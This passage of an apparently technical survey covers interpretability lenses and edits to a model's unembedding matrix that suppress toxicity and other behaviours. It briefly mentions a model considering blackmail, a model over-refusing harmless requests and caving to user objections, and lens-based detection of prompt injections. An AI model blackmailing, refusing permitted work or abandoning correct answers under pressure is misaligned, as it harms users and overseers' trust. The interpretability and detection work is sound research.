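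Finally, the lens can only list tokens. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no row of its own in W. A list also leaves out how its entries relate, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to correct the state before W reads it. Their tuned lens computes

softmax(W · norm(Ah + b)),

with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. A can undo a change of coordinates, and b can stand in for the average of the missing additions. Training adjusts both to bring the result as close as possible to the model's own final prediction, while the model itself stays fixed.

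The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families the researchers tested, and much less bias. It also gave readable predictions in early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The researchers used its predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. But a simpler method, which measured how unusual the middle-layer states were without turning them into tokens, also scored 1.00 and did about as well overall.

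Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens is trained, so A and b can learn to infer the answer from clues in the state, even if the model hasn't computed it yet or never uses those clues. To try to rule out the second possibility, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, then replaced the state's component along each one with its average and let the model finish. The directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens relies on directions the model uses, but it doesn't show that the listed tokens describe what the model has computed so far.

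Later comparisons suggest that tuned lenses often miss intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question that required identifying Mars and then its color. In later layers, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens already showed "red" 38% of the way through the layers and kept showing it, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which favors showing the final answer over the intermediate step.

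In the first third of the layers, A was nearly the identity, and the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text. Much of the improvement in those layers may therefore come from better guessing which tokens are common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found that common tokens dominate the tuned lens's early predictions, but concluded from its own checks that these predictions reflect information in those layers. The two studies used different models, so both could be right. On image tokens, *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language and vision models and lowered it for the other three pairs.

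### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their study in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, their method applies a matrix to the state before W, but they calculate the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to predict. The Jacobian of the later layers differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. They also averaged over positions, including the effect of a push at one position on the final states at all later positions. With J̄ for the average, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, computes

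softmax(W · norm(J̄h)).

The logit lens is the special case in which J̄ is the identity.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, explains why using the Jacobian should differ from training a correction. A trained correction predicts what the final state usually looks like when the current state contains, say, "basketball", so it includes everything that later layers typically compute from that concept. The Jacobian measures which tokens would become more likely if the state contained slightly more "basketball", a change too small to set off new computation.

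The rows of WJ̄ give each token a direction at the earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions were noticeably active at a time in the middle layers. They call the set of states made from a few such directions the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the hidden states. But the directions for all the tokens together span most of the hidden-state space, so removing a few fixed directions would not remove the J-space.

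The researchers also tested whether the model uses the concepts the lens shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the state's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged, and the model answered 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

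Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. In another test, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states instead of using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part had only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of questions.

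The swaps work better for some concepts than for others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full study, swaps of this kind succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. They succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words.

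### How the readings differ

The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones. On the Mars question, both showed "Mars" and then "red" in the same later layers. Before that, the J-lens showed "color", while the logit lens showed only meaningless fragments. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept. The J-lens ranked the concept higher in all six, but its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens direction did. In roughly the first third of the layers, neither lens gave readable results.

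The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token in most layers. The researchers regard this as an advantage, since a lens that predicts the output well tends to hide the steps before it. This difference also makes results hard to compare. When someone fitted J-lenses to two small GPT-2 models, the logit lens did better at nearly every layer, but the test measured how well the lenses predicted tokens, not how well they recovered intermediate concepts.

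Tests on other large models have given mixed results. The review reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The results for multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step questions, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris are related in a simple linear way. Even so, the replication does not rule out the "8 inside spider" explanation for Qwen.

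For DeepSeek V3, the choice of lens hardly mattered. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) had the model add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The logit lens showed both numbers and their sum in the hidden states at the dots. A J-lens showed each of them most clearly at the same layer and position as the logit lens did, with accuracy within two percentage points. Brauer and colleagues also subtracted the average reading across examples to remove tokens that the lens favors in every text. This takes little computation and partly corrects the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured.

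A single average Jacobian also has limits. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that in models that run the same layers repeatedly, a J-lens aimed at the last state gave no useful readings, but lenses aimed at nearer states did and also passed causal tests.

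### What a reading is evidence for

When an unexpected but relevant token appears near the top of a list, the hidden state probably contains that information in a form W can decode. This evidence is weaker if the token often appears there anyway. The review suggests that English tokens may have slightly longer rows than tokens in other languages, which would put them at the top more often and make a model seem to work in English more than it does. With the tuned lens, the token may also have come from the correction.

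A token's presence in a lens's output doesn't show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the J-lens showed "Spanish" in every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked for the language or for a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still wrote in Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

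The J-lens can also miss information the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, yet the J-lens showed practically no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping them changed the model's answer. Concepts that take several tokens are even easier to miss. When a model was considering blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragment "black".

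*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for such misses in six models on 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses. For each task, Nadaf made a steering vector from the difference between hidden states with and without worked examples. In 10 of the 72 task-model pairs, steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, although the logit lens placed that answer among the top ten tokens in at most 10% of cases at any layer. The opposite pattern occurred in only three pairs.

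Not all of these are failures of the lens. Nadaf took the readings without steering, and the unsteered model may not have computed the answer. The steering vector may have caused later layers to compute it. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps between the lens and steering, but it could only rescale and shift individual coordinates, so it could not have undone a rotation. In five of the ten cases, a small neural network could extract the answer from the unsteered states, and these are the clearest misses. Nadaf used a control task to screen out networks that had only learned which answers were common.

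Suppose a state has a 50% chance of containing a concept, and a lens shows the concept's token in 70% of the cases where the concept is present and 1% of the cases where it is absent. Seeing the token raises the probability that the concept is present to about 99%, but not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 23%. If the lens shows the token in just 20% of the cases where the concept is present, not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 45%.

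Failing to detect a concept with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it, unless the same lens at the same layer does detect the concept in texts where the model is known to use it. This check must also use the same unembedding matrix W, because weakening a direction in W also weakens any signal the lens could detect along that direction.

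## Suppressing behavior by editing the unembedding matrix

The most direct way to keep a word out of a model's output is to change its logit. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a standard set of prompts for measuring toxic text, tried two such methods on GPT-2. One set the probability of every word on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. The other learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and raised the logits of the non-toxic tokens. Both methods treat each token separately. If toxic language depends on certain directions of the final hidden state, an edit to W that weakens those directions should make many toxic words less likely at once, including words not on any list.

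### EigenShift

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, turned this idea into a method called EigenShift, which needs no training. The model first continues a set of prompts, and a classifier marks the toxic tokens in its text. The researchers collect the final hidden states from which the model predicted toxic tokens and those from which it predicted other tokens. They then decompose W and compute, for each singular direction vᵢ,

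Δᵢ = (average of vᵢ · h before toxic tokens) − (average of vᵢ · h before other tokens).

They select the k directions with the highest Δᵢ, multiply their singular values by a factor α below 1, and put the matrix back together. Since Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, the result is

W′ = W(I − (1 − α)P),

where P is the sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ over the selected directions. Multiplying a hidden state by P keeps only its part along those directions. The edit therefore has the same effect as shrinking that part of the final hidden state by the factor α and leaving W alone.

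The selection rule depends on the sign of each singular direction, which is arbitrary. Reversing a direction leaves W unchanged but turns a Δᵢ of 0.8 into −0.8, which moves the direction from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Ranking by absolute value would fix this, but the paper describes a ranking by Δᵢ itself.

A high Δᵢ also doesn't guarantee that shrinking the direction will help. Suppose moving along a direction raises the logit of "idiot". If the average coordinate is 2 before toxic tokens and 1 before others, halving it lowers the logit in both cases, but more before toxic tokens. If the averages are 1 and −1, halving still lowers the logit before toxic tokens, but raises it in harmless contexts, where the negative coordinate was lowering it. If they are −1 and −3, Δᵢ is again 2, but halving raises the logit in both cases.

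### Results on five models

Shaik and colleagues measured toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on English Wikipedia. The percentage changes below are recomputed from the paper's raw values.

| Model | Toxicity | Change | Perplexity | Change | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.13% → 4.71% | −57.7% | 6.23 → 9.84 | +57.9% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89% → 4.65% | −53.0% | 6.26 → 9.89 | +58.0% | 57.7% |
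| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% → 8.01% | −9.0% | 22.14 → 21.97 | −0.8% | 16.5% |
| MPT-7B | 11.13% → 2.33% | −79.1% | 6.80 → 6.90 | +1.5% | 87.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74% → 3.24% | −66.7% | 8.99 → 9.33 | +3.8% | 78.9% |

Editing the matrix removes most of the toxicity from MPT and Falcon with almost no increase in perplexity. In LLaMA-2 and Mistral, it reduces toxicity less and raises perplexity a lot. GPT-2 XL hardly changes.

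Some of the paper's percentages are wrong. For Falcon, it reports the composite score, 78.86%, as the toxicity reduction. For MPT, it reports a 99.75% reduction for Aura, a competing method that weakens individual neurons according to how well they detect toxic text. Aura lowered toxicity from 11.13% to 2.83%, a reduction of 74.6%. This error also raises Aura's composite score to 93.94%, when it should be about 81%. With that correction, EigenShift has the highest score on all five models, whereas the paper ranks it behind Aura on MPT.

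The composite score is the harmonic mean of two numbers,

S = 2TQ / (T + Q), with Q = 1 / (1 + |P|).

T is the fraction of toxicity removed, and P here is the relative change in perplexity. For LLaMA-2, T is 0.577 and Q is 0.633, so their harmonic mean, S, is 0.604. The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low, so a method can't score well by producing gibberish. One of the paper's baselines, which sets the neurons associated with toxicity to zero, reduced LLaMA-2's toxicity to 0% but raised its perplexity to about 43,500, for a score of 0.0003.

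The score penalizes moderate damage much less. A method that removed all toxicity but doubled perplexity would score 67%, higher than EigenShift's score on LLaMA-2. The score also penalizes improvements in perplexity because it uses the absolute value of the change. Aura's score on GPT-2 XL was reduced because it lowered perplexity by 6.8%.

The edit worked well in four larger models, reducing toxicity by 51% to 61%. Perplexity rose by 38% in LLaMA-13B, 15% in Falcon-30B, 5% in LLaMA-70B and 1% in Mixtral 8×7B. On three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the accuracy of the five smaller models changed by at most three percentage points. As with the truncation of Phi-2, this test compares only a few answer letters, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

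### How many directions it takes

The main result for LLaMA-2 uses α = 0 and k = 1,024, which deletes a quarter of the model's 4,096 singular directions. The appendix also gives toxicity for other settings, with perplexity shown here in parentheses.

| Directions edited | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.28% (6.23) | 9.35% (6.23) | 9.33% (6.23) | 9.42% (6.24) |
| 41 | 9.37% (6.23) | 9.38% (6.24) | 9.26% (6.25) | 9.37% (6.26) |
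| 410 | 9.38% (6.23) | 9.33% (6.34) | 9.38% (6.64) | 9.21% (6.75) |
| 1,024 | 8.97% (6.23) | 7.27% (6.76) | 5.65% (8.73) | 4.71% (9.84) |

The results barely change across the first three rows. Deleting the five top-ranked directions works no better than weakening them by 10%, and even deleting 410 makes little difference. This suggests that toxicity, at least in LLaMA-2, is not concentrated in a handful of singular directions.

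The flat rows also cast doubt on the baseline. As α approaches 1, the edit disappears, so toxicity should approach the 11.13% reported for the unedited model. Instead it approaches about 9.3%. Rounding errors in the decomposition are far too small to explain the gap, so the 11.13% most likely comes from a different run or sample of prompts. If the true baseline is about 9.3%, the headline reduction is closer to 50% than 58%. Shaik and colleagues also recommend starting with α = 0.9 because it seems to lower toxicity without raising perplexity. Against the lower baseline, that reduction would shrink from 19% to about 4% with 1,024 directions.

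The researchers also tried negative values of the factor α, which reverse the selected directions. They describe this as amplifying toxicity, but toxicity fell in their results. With 1,024 directions, toxicity was 1.41% and perplexity was 64.9 at α = −0.5, while at α = −1 toxicity was 0.48% and perplexity was 448,801. Completely incoherent text rarely counts as toxic, so damage to the model can by itself produce a low toxicity score.

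Damage, as measured by perplexity, only partly explains the drop in toxicity. Deleting 410 directions and halving 1,024 both raised perplexity to about 6.75, but toxicity was 9.21% after the deletion and 7.27% after the halving. A mild edit spread over many directions lowered toxicity more than a drastic edit of the directions the method ranks highest.

### Damping and temperature

The broadest possible edit multiplies every singular value by the same factor c. Then W′ = cW, every logit is c times its old value, and the probabilities are

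softmax(cℓ) = softmax(ℓ/τ), with τ = 1/c.

Halving all the singular values of the unembedding matrix halves every logit, which is the same as setting the temperature to 2. Temperature is a generation setting, τ, that divides all logits before the softmax. Raising it lowers the model's confidence without reordering the tokens, as entropy neurons do.

Damping only some directions can come close to this. In the four-token model, the first direction separates cup and glass from table and zebra. Here are the predictions after "She poured the milk into the":

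| Edit | cup | glass | table | zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All singular values halved | 50% | 45% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| First singular value halved | 52% | 43% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| First singular value set to zero | 28% | 23% | 25% | 25% |

Halving the first singular value has nearly the same effect as doubling the temperature. Removing the first singular direction altogether gives "zebra" a probability of 25%, because nothing else in W lowered its probability as a place for milk. "Cup" and "glass" lose probability to whichever tokens the direction had been suppressing, whether or not those tokens make sense.

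Raising the temperature can by itself lower a toxicity score. If a prompt ends with "he's full of", a swear word may be the most likely continuation, and a higher temperature makes it less likely. In a neutral context, the same change makes rare insults more likely. The net effect depends on the prompts, and the score is more likely to fall if many of them invite swearing.

A test of EigenShift therefore needs two controls. One would edit the same number of randomly chosen directions, with α adjusted to produce the same rise in perplexity. The other would leave W unchanged and raise the temperature until perplexity rose by the same amount. If the selected directions matter for toxicity, editing them should reduce it more than either control does. The paper and its appendix include neither control, so the 58% can't be attributed to the choice of directions.

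*Head Pursuit* (2025) reversed the output of 8 to 32 attention heads that it had linked to toxic words, and the model produced fewer toxic continuations. Reversing the output of randomly chosen heads, as a control, tended to leave toxicity unchanged or raise it.

### A second test of EigenShift

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran EigenShift's official code on four models and compared it with their own method. Their toxicity figures are much higher than those of Shaik and colleagues because they used harder prompts, chosen to provoke toxic text, and reported the average score from a toxicity classifier. Each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity.

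| Model | Unedited | EigenShift | Singh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39%, 7.71 | 34.60%, 11.60 | 31.39%, 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29%, 8.96 | 24.64%, 13.21 | 25.94%, 12.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89%, 13.35 | 44.82%, 25.54 | 36.21%, 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25%, 30.01 | 54.90%, 30.02 | 53.93%, 30.16 |

EigenShift reduced toxicity on Mistral-7B by 31%, compared with 53% in the original paper. On GPT-J, it reduced toxicity by 12% but nearly doubled perplexity. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and reading fell by 3.3 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 2.8 for GPT-J, showing the harm to performance more clearly than the MMLU results did.

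The competing method chooses its directions differently. For each toxic token y that the model wrote, Singh and colleagues compute the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state would raise that token's log-probability fastest. It can be written in terms of the rows of W:

g = w_y − Σ pₜwₜ.

This vector is the toxic token's row minus the average of all rows, weighted by each token's current probability. A singular value decomposition of many such vectors gives the 1,024 directions that account for most of their variation, and the method shrinks the hidden state along them, by half in Mistral-7B. These directions come from the contrast between toxic words and the other words the model might have written there. EigenShift is limited to the singular directions of W, which may not align with that contrast.

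Singh and colleagues offer another reason for their better results. They prove that changing the hidden state by a linear map is more restrictive than changing W freely, and argue that this restriction should make their edit generalize better. But their edit and EigenShift both have the form W(I − βP), so the proof applies to both methods and does not distinguish between them.

The method probably brought no improvement in GPT-2 Medium because it uses 1,024 directions in every model, and this model's hidden state has only 1,024 coordinates. If the collected vectors span the whole space, P is the identity matrix. Shrinking by 10%, the setting for this model, then multiplies every logit by 0.9, which is equivalent to raising the temperature to 1.11. Singh and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the small model's limited capacity. But DETOX, which edits the inner layers, lowered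 toxicity in the same model from 54.25% to 24.49%, so small size alone doesn't make a model hard to detoxify.

### One map for every context

An output edit of this kind applies the same linear map to every final hidden state. It changes the logit of token t by

−(1 − α) wₜ · Ph.

The edit's effect on the logits depends on the context only through Ph, the part of the state along the edited directions. If two states have the same Ph, the edit changes each token's logit by the same amount in both, even if the states differ in other directions.

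Removing a direction from the unembedding matrix can suppress one use of a word more than another only if the earlier layers have already separated the two uses along that direction. For example, "kill" can appear in a threat or in a computing manual that explains how to kill a process. Suppose the row for "kill" extends 2 units along the removed direction and the row for "stop" extends 0. If the hidden states in both contexts extend 1.5 units along it, the edit lowers the logit of "kill" by 3 in both and divides its odds against "stop" by e³, or about 20. The edit then suppresses the correct term in the manual as much as the threat. If the manual's hidden state extends only 0.2 units along the direction, the logit of "kill" in the manual falls by 0.4 and its odds against "stop" fall by a factor of about 1.5.

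In one example from *Redefining Experts*, the unedited model continued a news-like prompt with an allegation of rape, and after EigenShift it described the same event as an assault. A newspaper would consider the new wording less accurate, though Shaik and colleagues present it as a neutral alternative that preserves the meaning. The edit suppressed an unpleasant word even though reporting a crime isn't abusive.

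Editing only some hidden states can work better than editing all of them. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the final hidden states to predict whether the next token would be toxic, and edited a state only when the classifier predicted toxicity. In Mistral-7B, this reduced toxicity to 28.60% with a perplexity of 8.58, compared with 31.39% and 9.19 when they edited every state. No single replacement for the unembedding matrix W can reproduce this conditional edit, because switching the edit on and off isn't a linear operation.

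### LM-Steer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, learn the linear map from examples instead of choosing directions to shrink. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each row wₜ of W with

wₜ + εMwₜ,

where M is a learned d × d matrix and ε sets the strength. Training raises the probability of non-toxic comments with the map at strength ε and of toxic comments with it at −ε. The rest of the model stays fixed. For GPT-2 Large, M has about 1.6 million entries, or 0.2% of the model's parameters. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses a cheaper version as a baseline, with M limited to rank 64.

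A learned matrix can do something that damping can't. If M = abᵀ for two vectors a and b, the logit of token t changes by

ε(h · a)(b · wₜ).

The size of the change depends on the hidden state's coordinate along a, and the change affects tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix have a component along b. M could therefore use one direction to detect signs of an argument and another to lower the logits of insults, whereas damping has to use the same direction for both.

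In the smallest GPT-2 model, LM-Steer lowered the average maximum toxicity score from 0.527 to 0.296. This metric takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it across prompts. Perplexity rose from 25.45 to 36.87. This perplexity measures how well GPT-2 Large predicts the generated text, so it isn't comparable with EigenShift's. In GPT-J-6B, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.364 to 0.265 with almost no change in perplexity.

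Human raters saw a smaller difference. Four students compared 50 generations from LM-Steer with 50 from GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 19.0%, and called the rest ties.

Han and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a soft blacklist that learns one fixed number per token and adds it to that token's logit in every context. This is a useful control because it shows how much of the improvement needs any sensitivity to context. For GPT-2 Large:

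| Measure | LM-Steer | Soft blacklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average highest toxicity | 0.249 | 0.270 |
| Probability of toxic text | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| Perplexity, toxicity test | 28.26 | 18.28 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| Perplexity, positive sentiment test | 41.20 | 99.46 |

Fixed word penalties achieve most of LM-Steer's reduction in toxicity, and the resulting text is more predictable. They fall further short of LM-Steer on sentiment, where the model has to turn a negative opening into a positive text and the right words depend more on context. The toxicity benchmark is a weak test of whether an edit captures anything more general than vocabulary, since a list of word penalties can nearly solve it.

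Han and colleagues prove that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other, which no blacklist can do. But the proof uses a model with a separate dimension for every possible opening of a text. A real model has only a few thousand dimensions, so the theorem doesn't establish what LM-Steer can do there. Han and colleagues describe the method as better suited to wording than to things like persuasion or logical reasoning.

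Adding a constant vector s to every final hidden state is no more flexible than a blacklist, since it adds the same numbers, Ws, to the logits each time and so favors the same tokens throughout the text. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) shows that this gives little control over a whole text. It searched for vectors that would make a small transformer reproduce a given sentence. Vectors added in a middle layer recovered the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU-4, which measures matching word sequences. Vectors added at the unembedding matrix scored 6.72. A vector added in a middle layer can have a different effect at each position because the later layers combine it with the text so far.

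*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) relaxes this by using a separate vector for each position, but notes that even then only some output distributions are possible. The rank of W still limits the logits, as it does with EigenShift and LM-Steer. Methods that change the logits directly don't have this limit. For example, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) computes a table of token scores from labeled texts and uses it to adjust the logits during generation.

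### Editing only the first token

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these methods, which targets three behaviors of chat models: refusing harmless requests, calling tools such as a calculator when they aren't needed, and giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Each behavior depends heavily on how the answer begins, so the method edits only the prediction of the first token.

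They start from pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt and subtract the final hidden states of one from those of the other. They usually remove the average difference, then take up to eight directions along which the differences vary most. The edit shrinks, removes, or reverses the hidden state's component along these directions. This is mathematically the same operation as EigenShift's, but it uses far fewer directions and derives them from the behavior instead of from W.

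As a control, the researchers edited random subspaces of the same dimension in Qwen3-4B, scaled to change the logits by the same amount overall. These edits had almost no effect on behavior, while editing the chosen directions improved all three tasks. This is much better evidence than any available for EigenShift. However, this scaling counts every token equally, as does the squared logit distance in Xu's experiments, so matching the change in probabilities would be a stricter control.

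He, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the edit works best where the hidden states already differ along the edited directions. For the tool task, they trained two classifiers to predict whether a prompt needed a tool, one on the full hidden state and the other on its eight coordinates along those directions. Among the prompts the model had got wrong, the edit corrected 56.8% of those that both classifiers got right, 36.9% of those that only the full-state classifier got right, and 16.0% of those that both got wrong. The hidden state often contained the needed information, but the edit was less effective when that information lay outside the eight directions.

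Editing the matrix lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of unnecessary tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9%, but it also lowered the rate of necessary calls from 99.7% to 80.9%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of unnecessary calls fell from 100% to 68.3% and the rate of necessary calls from 98.3% to 86.6%. The states for the two kinds of prompt evidently overlap along the edited directions, so an edit strong enough to prevent many unnecessary calls also prevents some necessary ones.

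After an edit to suppress refusals, Qwen3-4B answered 72.2% of harmless requests, up from 57.3%, while its refusal rate for unsafe requests stayed at 70.5%. The refusal rate for unsafe requests didn't change in the other two models either. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit on separate prompts, accepting only settings that didn't lower this rate.

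## Whether an output edit removes a behavior or hides it

Output edits like these change what a model writes, but not what its layers compute from a given text. If an editor removes the singular direction v from W completely, the new matrix is

W′ = W(I − vvᵀ),

which no longer carries anything along v into the logits. But the number v · h is still part of the hidden state h, because the layers that produced h are the same as before.

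In the four-token model, removing the third direction sets the third column of W to zero. After "She poured the milk into the", cup and glass now both get a logit of 3 and a probability of about 50%. The hidden state is still (1, 0, 0.2), so the original W would still give 55% for cup and 45% for glass. Halving the third singular value hides even less, because cup's lead only shrinks from ten percentage points to five, and a program that always picks the most likely token still writes "cup".

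An output edit can still change hidden states during generation, because each new token becomes part of the input. Once the edited model writes "glass" where the original would have written "cup", its later hidden states come from a different text, and the rest of the answer can change too. *HeadEdit* relies on this effect when it edits only the first token. But if both models read the same text, their hidden states are identical at every layer and position, so a fair comparison has to use the same fixed text for both.

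With tied weights, the edit reaches the earlier layers too, unless the editor makes a separate copy of the matrix for the output. In the four-token model, cup and glass would both have the input vector (3, 0, 0), so the model could no longer tell which of the two words a prompt contained. It would lose this information for every prompt, including harmless ones. The layers can still write along v when they infer the same information from other words.

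### Tests that separate removal from hiding

An output edit hides a behavior if the behavior no longer shows in the output but the model still has what it needs to produce it. In practice, the best standard for removal is a comparison with a model that never learned the behavior. Four kinds of test are common.

| Test | What a recovery shows | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the hidden states | The states contain the information | This kind of probe can't find it, but a stronger one might |
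| Apply the logit lens with the original W | The states contain the information in a form that the old matrix can read | The target tokens don't appear, but the information may have another form |
| Ask in other words or another language | The suppression depends on the wording | The suppression covers the wordings tried |
| Retrain the model briefly | Something useful survived, if the behavior returns faster than in a model that never had it | The model has little head start under the training tried |

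The first two tests are unnecessary for an output edit if the model has separate input and output matrices, because the edit doesn't change the hidden states. A probe therefore gives the same result before and after the edit, and the lens with the original W reproduces the original prediction exactly at the last layer.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy sets a lower limit on what a hidden state contains only if researchers compare that accuracy with a null baseline. A probe with enough parameters can find patterns in almost any set of vectors.

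Paraphrases and translations are a different kind of test because they can succeed or fail regardless of what the hidden states contain. Removing v lowers the logit of token t by (v · h)(wₜ · v). If a French insult's row in the unembedding matrix is at right angles to v, the edit doesn't change its logit, even if it strongly suppresses the English equivalent.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar unevenness with a method that edits the vectors individual neurons add to the hidden state and leaves W unchanged. For some tokens, the edit achieved only a small part of the intended change. All 28 memorized texts remained recoverable where the edit typically achieved less than 5% of that change, compared with 43% of 256 texts where it achieved at least 20%.

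### Erasing a concept from a table of vectors

The closest precedent for removing a direction from W is work on older word vectors, which also form a table with one row per word. A 2016 method estimates a gender direction v from pairs such as "he" and "she". It then subtracts the component along v from the row of each word that should be gender-neutral, replacing wₜ with wₜ − (wₜ · v)v. By the method's own measure, this removes the gender bias completely.

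Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the edit had removed the gender bias from the word vectors. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half towards each gender, and used an algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the unedited vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original bias from the edited vectors, and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% before the edit. Chance is 50% in both tests.

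A second method trains new vectors so that gender information collects in one coordinate, which users can then drop. It hid more of the bias than the first method in the sorting test, where accuracy was 85.6%, but less in the classifier test, where accuracy was 96.5%. The tests used words with unusually strong gender associations, so the bias of a typical word would be harder to recover.

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that removing one direction barely changes which words are similar. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". An output edit can fail in the same way. It leaves v · h in the hidden state, and it may also leave much of the concept in the other directions of W′, where the concept can still affect the logits.

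Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues worked out exactly when a linear edit prevents this, in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every class. (The proof measures performance by a convex loss, which includes the usual training losses.) Suppose the hidden states have average μ₁ when a concept is present and μ₂ when it is absent. A linear map P then hides the concept from linear classifiers exactly when

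P(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0.

The edited matrix W′ is such a map from hidden states to logits. If v is the only direction it sends to zero, it hides the concept only when μ₁ − μ₂ is parallel to v. There is no particular reason for a singular direction of W to be parallel to μ₁ − μ₂, since it depends on the rows of W and not on how hidden states differ between contexts. Suppose two kinds of context differ on average by (0.3, 0, 0.4) in the four-token model. Removing the third direction leaves a difference of 0.3 along the first, which still shifts the logits of cup and glass by 0.9.

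LEACE, the method that the paper is named after, starts from the averages instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, with δ = μ₁ − μ₂, overall average m and covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This edit subtracts just enough of δ from each vector x to make the two averages equal. It changes the vectors least, on average, of all the edits that combine a linear map with a constant shift and meet this condition.

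### What linear erasure does not cover

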